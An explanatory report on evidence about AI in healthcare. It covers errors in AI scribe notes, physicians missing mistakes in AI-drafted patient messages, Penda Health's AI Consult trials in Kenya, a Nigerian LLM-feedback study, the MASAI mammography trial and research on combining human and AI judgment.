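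A third of the findings were wrong statements, such as a heart tracing recorded as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it. Another 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

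Some errors might not occur in a clinic where the AI scribe has access to the patient's record. For example, when one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still contained an error.

### What a panel of AI models can establish

The panel provides good evidence that most of the listed errors are real. Each comes with quotations from the transcript, so a person can check it. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, both also accepted all 13 of the panel's rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. The panel may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever error someone shows them.

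The panel can't establish how often scribes err, because the error rate it finds depends heavily on its instructions. Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 review a fifth of the notes again, with instructions to keep any proposed error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79% of the proposed errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instructions.

| Reviewer and instructions | Notes with a confirmed error |
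|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 96.5% |

The headline figure of one note in three therefore reflects one strict standard, and it excludes any error that Opus 5 did not propose.

The census included no human notes, so it also doesn't show that AI scribes write worse notes than people do. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own evaluation, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports an independent comparison on five standardized cases, in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes by 18 people. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its products in the census.

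### Why reading a draft doesn't reveal what is missing

The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but confirming an omission requires finding a fact in the transcript, checking that it appears nowhere in the note, and deciding that it belonged there. The models were given the transcript, but clinicians often have only their memory of the visit, and nothing in the draft prompts them to search their memory for what is missing.

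The gap partly reflects judgments about importance. Among the candidates that the panel rated highly important, it confirmed omissions about as often as other errors. In the human audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors, so the low share of omissions in the census doesn't mean that scribes seldom leave things out.

In a companion study by the same group, AI judges could tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly reliably, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with a missing fact. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission.

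### The Yale students who wrote first

A clinician could also decide what belongs in a note before reading the draft. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied something close to this at Yale. All 104 first-year medical students wrote a note after examining an actor playing a patient. Then 47 volunteers received the AI scribe's note on the same encounter and revised their own. Raters scored both versions without knowing which was which.

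The revisions made little difference in nine of the ten parts of the note. The exception was the chief complaint (the reason for the visit), whose average score fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which the scribe had included there in only 8 of the 47 notes. Some students may have deleted the duration from their own notes to match the scribe's shorter version. But the drop was only borderline significant, and with ten comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

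More than half of the first-year students agreed that the scribe's note left out important details, which they could see by comparing it with the complete note each had already written. Because these reviewers were students and had written their own notes first, the study can't support Axios's interpretation that scribes help only in tandem with professional reviewers. In a clinic the draft comes first, and a doctor who wrote a full note before opening it would lose the time the scribe was meant to save.

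### Faulty replies to patients

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

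At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error. Five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least another 20% must therefore have edited each draft but left the error in, so editing a draft doesn't prove that the physician checked it.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If serious errors are rarer in daily work, the low-prevalence effect could make physicians miss a larger share of them, but physicians may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting. The reported figures don't show how many of the physicians would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis if they had written the replies themselves.

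### Editing in daily use

Clinicians appear to be more selective at work than in the simulation, which asked physicians to work from every draft. A doctor in a clinic can ignore a bad draft and write a new reply. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so some of the editing was probably cutting.

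The time saved on replies is small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts save about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing may offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply themselves.

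There is less evidence on the editing of notes, and *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that few studies measure it. The review cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. That is much better than the result in the message simulation, but a misheard word is visible on the page, so the finding may not apply to omissions.

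### Time saved and errors let through

Two randomized trials provide the best evidence on how much time scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to neither. Those with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group.

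*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a larger time saving from a third scribe, Abridge. Among 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin, it cut the time spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour workday, after the researchers removed outliers. Both trials also found signs of less exhaustion, though the time saved may not be the main reason. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, one of the researchers behind a study of more than 8,000 clinicians says the modest savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

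Escaped errors could cancel out a saving as small as UCLA's. Physicians used Nabla in about 30% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds each. If an escaped error later takes an hour of someone's time, one additional escaped error in every 46 notes would use up the saving. If 24.8% of drafts contained an error, as in the census when invented identities and dates are excluded, clinicians would have to fix about nine in ten faulty drafts to break even.

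Many errors will never take up anyone's time. Clinicians also make mistakes when they type their own notes, and these should be subtracted from the total. But a few errors, such as the invented aspirin allergy, could do far more harm than the loss of an hour's work.

The trials provide little evidence about errors that escaped review. UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild safety event, but physicians could report only the errors they noticed. In Wisconsin, an AI judge gave 7,966 notes an average score of 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. Since AI judges in the companion study could barely detect missing facts, that score is weak evidence that the notes were complete.

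### Who reviews, and whether anyone measures it

Clinicians who used to type their notes now read, cut and correct AI drafts. For others, AI replaces a human scribe. At Wisconsin, the number of practitioners using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Switching from a human scribe to AI can leave doctors with more work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which physicians wrote more of the note themselves, and spent longer on it, with an AI scribe than with a human one.

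Health systems can measure the time clinicians spend in notes, but this combines typing, reading and editing. It falls when a scribe saves typing, but also when a clinician stops reading carefully. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. UCLA's Nabla group spent 3 minutes 49 seconds on an entire note. The cases differed and most of the UCLA visits didn't use the scribe, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give some reason to wonder how closely busy clinicians read.

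In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Five measured efficiency and satisfaction, but none tested the effect on clinicians' reasoning or systematically compared the content of AI and human notes. Ekstrom considers it an open question how automation bias works when the AI writes the account of the visit. Fox and colleagues didn't measure which errors a clinician would catch before signing, and they propose studying this next.

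Regulators already rely on clinicians to check the drafts. Great Britain doesn't class a scribe as a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review, and according to Fox and colleagues, this decision depends on that review. NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing the notes. An audit that compared the recording, the draft and the signed note would show what share of the draft's errors clinicians catch, but the clinic would have to keep recordings of private conversations.

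## Primary care clinics where the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, a clinician examines the patient, writes the note and decides on treatment, and an AI tool checks the clinician's work for mistakes. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, software doesn't lose concentration when little happens, so it can review every visit. But the clinician must still decide whether each of the tool's objections is right.

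### How AI Consult works

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. A green check mark means no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing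 but doesn't have to act on it. Unlike most assistants, the tool starts without a request, but it can't change the officer's plan.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

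In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but that some officers skipped it when a case looked familiar. An on-request tool can't catch errors when the clinician sees no reason to use it, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

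### The 2025 study of errors

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. For 5,666 of them, 108 physicians rated the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Physicians judged which visits contained errors, and their standard was somewhat uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. OpenAI funded the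 study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote it.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians therefore spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although they also avoided other errors in that time.

The physicians found an error in 34% of the treatment plans that ended with a green check mark, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert. Njeri takes some of the feedback to mean "you're on the right track". A clinician who reads a green mark that way may check a wrong plan less carefully, though the study didn't test for this.

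### The randomized trial

It is unclear from the 2025 study whether the tool helped patients recover. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients more thoroughly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool (52 officers) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This is a cluster-randomized trial because each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. If each officer had used the tool for only some patients, they could have applied what they learned from it to the others.

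Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two physicians from an independent panel of six judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool helped. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, and the reviewers attributed none of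 these events to the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although more patients failed treatment with the tool than without it. Both can be true because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 8.6% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively.

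Suppose that one of two clinics treats sicker patients and that the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

The overall failure rate is higher with the tool only because most of the patients seen with it came from the clinic where failures are common. This is called Simpson's paradox. Something similar probably happened in the trial, and differences between individual officers could have added to it. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model and is imprecise. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

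The trial was too small to detect a 23% reduction in failures. Its planners had aimed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an advisory tool. Under the same assumptions, a trial would have needed roughly 40,000 patients to detect the 23% reduction, and more than 100,000 to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital stays.

### Better notes without healthier patients

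The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Several things could keep this improvement from showing up in patients' health two weeks later.

Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that pass without treatment. One of the trial's researchers says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore make only a small difference to outcomes. Better control of blood pressure might prevent a stroke years later but would change little within 14 days. Penda also already audits its clinicians' work, so the tool had less to correct than it might have elsewhere. Many of the officers in the control group had probably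 used the button version in 2024 and may have remembered some of what they learned from it.

Whether patients seek more care is also an imperfect sign of the quality of the care they received. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may expect a drug they don't need and go elsewhere if they don't get it.

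The notes may have improved more than the care did. Officers in the tool group could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a note could become more complete without any change in the patient's care. The trial's more specific measures give some support to this explanation. The tool made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognized malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to use the model, but the researchers added this analysis afterwards.

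### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues had the panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
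| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Officers rejected 22% of the good advice, which is under-reliance. They followed at least part of the bad advice in 25 of 42 cases, which is over-reliance. They rejected bad advice more often than good, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they fully followed about a fifth of each.

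The panel judged only 28.4% of the officers' decisions justified. In 487 of the 716 decisions it considered unjustified, the officer had followed part of the advice rather than ignoring it. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow it partly.

That is a strict standard, and the experts applied it without seeing the patients. An officer might order the recommended test but keep the original drug because the patient couldn't afford the alternative. The experts also saw the tool's objection before they judged the officer's response, so they may have been too ready to side with it. The same may be true of the clinicians who checked scribe errors for Fox and colleagues. The rejected alerts clearly show some under-reliance, but the panel's figure of 71.6% is probably too high.

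The button version had more worrying results. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked for advice. The officers changed nothing in 62% of them. The advice led officers to remove or reduce a risk in 22% of the cases where their first notes contained one, but they at least partly adopted harmful advice in 58% of the cases where the tool gave it.

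When the researchers reviewed the advice that evaluators had rated most harmful, they found that much of it endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer can follow such advice by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires a change of plan, so officers did not necessarily find bad advice more convincing. AI reviewers do the most harm when they tend to miss the same things as the person they are checking.

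### Alert fatigue and other reasons to ignore advice

When a tool shows too many minor alerts, people stop paying attention to the important ones. Penda encountered this problem, called alert fatigue, during testing. At first, red alerts appeared whenever part of a patient's history was missing. The alerts were reasonable, but clearing them would have required officers to document far more than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the rule. A design fault also meant that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another review and produce a string of pop-ups.

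Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start of the 2025 study it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts did little better than those who couldn't. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which may have been due to chance, to 13%.

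Much of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on managers getting people to respond to the alerts. The randomized trial added no incentives to follow them, which may help explain its weaker results. The falling share of unresolved alerts is also limited evidence of better treatment, because an officer can clear an alert either by improving the treatment or just by typing what the tool checks for.

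Other advice was hard to act on. Staff told Obong'o and colleagues that the button version sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests their clinics didn't usually do. It also departed from Kenyan guidelines on dehydration and diabetes, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Such mistakes were uncommon, but they made officers trust the rest of the advice less. Ratings in the software didn't reflect these problems, because 99.5% were positive.

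Advice can also come too late. When Penda tried reviewing a plan only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the officer had often already explained it to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In one case early in the 2025 study, the tool recommended giving oxygen to a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the baby later died. The alerts didn't reliably appear on screen at that point, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

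A tool that reads only the record can't take into account what the officer left out of it. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports and found three in which the tool couldn't have helped, because the officer had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. An officer may also reject the tool's advice for a good reason that isn't in the notes.

### When a doctor sees the same patient

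*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by having a physician examine every patient. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers also have a three-year diploma, with more emphasis on prevention and basic care. For each of 660 patients, a worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a large language model (LLM) and revised the plan. A physician then saw the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error in the first weeks, only the later patients count toward these ratings.

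The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and in 95% of visits they said the feedback helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted needed medication slightly less often, in about 36% of cases instead of 38%, but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

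The laboratory results were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The feedback led workers to add 27 anemia tests, of which only one (about 4%) was positive, compared with 11% in the researchers' broader screening, so the model was not identifying the right patients to test. It did lead workers to drop many unnecessary malaria tests, but treatment for the three conditions was no more accurate overall.

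The researchers also asked academic physicians, who had only the written records, to review 59 patients selected mainly because the plans involved serious harm or changed a lot. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones, while the physicians who had met the same patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

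This makes the results from Penda harder to interpret, because in both studies doctors judged the diagnoses and treatment plans by reading records. The improvement may be real, but a plan can look better in the record without suiting the patient.

The Nigerian workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. Missing information was only part of the problem with the model's advice. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the workers', its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

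The physicians' plans aren't a perfect standard. The workers also knew their own plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment, so they may have considered the advice less carefully than usual. Penda's studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A current model would probably give better advice, but it still couldn't use facts that nobody had recorded.

### Whether less-trained staff did specialists' work

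At Penda, clinical officers were already doing work that physicians do in richer countries, and the tool did not extend what they were allowed to do. It seems to have replaced some advice from colleagues. Thirteen of the staff Obong’o and colleagues interviewed said it saved them time seeking second opinions, and one said officers used to go from room to room to find a colleague. In Njeri's case, the tool created work for a specialist, because the boy would otherwise have gone home.

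Officers seem to have learned from the alerts. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but not among the others. But neither Penda study compared officers who had the tool with physicians, so the studies can't show whether it closed the gap in skill.

The Nigerian study made that comparison, and the gap barely narrowed. The workers knew too little to choose well among the suggestions, although some economic models predict that such tools help the least knowledgeable most. In 77% of visits, the workers said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, and the feedback gives little reason to change that practice.

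Penda has nonetheless come to see the tool as part of normal care. Korom told Time that the company "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". That is reasonable for a tool that costs a few cents per patient and sometimes catches a heart defect. Using it to justify less supervision by doctors would be riskier, because doctors might catch some of the treatment errors that the tool marks green.

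## Breast screening where the AI decides how many specialists look

Penda's tool advised the one clinician each patient saw. In breast screening, AI can also decide how many specialists look at a case, so that they spend less time on cases where cancer is unlikely. A large Swedish trial of this approach found more cancers with far fewer readings.

### Two readers for every woman

Breast screening programs take X-ray images, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes double reading in Germany, where the PRAIM study compared it with an AI-supported version.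 The two radiologists read the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan.

Most second readings change nothing, since only about 6 in 1,000 women in PRAIM turned out to have cancer. Even with two readers, screening misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening detected about 70% of cancers.

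### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's screening program. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

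A radiologist still read every examination, but the second reading became review by exception. The AI could decide without anyone's approval that a woman would have only one reader, but it could not recall or clear her.

Double reading takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women. MASAI cut the radiologists' readings by 44%, to 1,120. Every woman still had one reader, so if we ignore consensus discussions, about 120 of the 1,000 must have had a second. Even if nobody had a second reader, the saving would be only 50%.

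| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second readings | 1,000 | about 120 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Readings per cancer found | 400 | 175 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 29% rise in cancers found along with the saving in work. The rise did not come from recalling women indiscriminately, since specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

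### No worse on interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which is the closest thing in screening to a rate of escaped errors. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93.

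The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening. To pass, it had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The best estimate was a rate 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI therefore passed, but the result is also compatible with no effect on interval cancers or a modest increase. To show that the AI reduced them, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below zero.

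The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers, including invasive ones (75 against 89) and those larger than two centimeters (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. For a program short of radiologists, "no worse" may still be enough, because the new method saves so much reading.

Better reading can't prevent every interval cancer, because some tumors aren't visible when the woman is screened. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases with three-dimensional images, 41% showed nothing at all. If about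 a third of the interval cancers in MASAI's control group were visible at screening, perfect reading would have lowered the rate from 1.76 to about 1.2 per 1,000. The drop to 1.55, if real, would be roughly a third of that reduction.

### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger evidence, but how to interpret it depends on what the additional cancers were. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so about 1.2 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women had no matching diagnosis in the control group within two years.

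Some of the extra cancers were presumably slow-growing ones that ordinary screening would have found in the next round or later. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to treatment they don't need. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers are mostly a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But that description would fit both a dangerous cancer caught early and a slow one that never needed treatment. Later screening rounds could help resolve this, because if the AI only brought diagnoses forward, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in the following years.

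The German data are more concerning. After adjustment, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Most of the increase, 0.6 per 1,000, was in ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

MASAI also tested one AI system in one country, with experienced radiologists. Less experienced ones might trust the marks on the images too much or be worse at reading alone. The trial introduced the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists find the extra cancers. Two years of follow-up also can't show whether radiologists who always see the marks lose some of their own skill.

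Sorting also changes how common cancer is in each group. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 have a visible cancer and 6 of them are among the 120 with a score of 10. Then 5% of the examinations with two readers would show cancer, but only about 0.2% of those with one reader would. The low-prevalence effect would make the remaining two cancers easier to miss, and there would be no second reader to catch them.

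### Why an accurate tool may not help an expert

A simpler plan would be to show every radiologist the AI's opinion and let them combine it with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays, not mammograms. For each case, the radiologists estimated the probability that a given abnormality was present, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these estimates with the averaged judgment of five chest specialists.

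The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions did influence them, since the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

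Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In simplified form, the model is

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added new information. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

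For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 30%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. Treating the two estimates as independent and giving both full weight would raise the chance to about 62%. Using the estimated weights would raise it to about 40%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the error smaller here, but the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction. In the model, counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse, while underweighting alone never does.

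The researchers then used radiologists' observed behavior to calculate who should handle each case. For one abnormality, airspace opacity, the best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost enough, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without AI help. The version of this policy with the fewest costly errors was more accurate than unassisted radiologists and saved about $4.90 of the $10 cost of a reading.

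This policy was calculated from the experiment, and no clinic has tried it. The "correct" answers were expert opinions, since most chest abnormalities have no definitive test. The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and might learn to use it better with more practice or feedback. In MASAI, unlike in the recommended policy, radiologists read every case and saw the AI's marks. Its good results support using AI to allocate the work, but they also count against the idea that radiologists can never benefit from seeing the AI's findings.

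### Who is better alone

Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to radiologists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

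When people were better than the AI to begin with, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
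|---|---|---|---|
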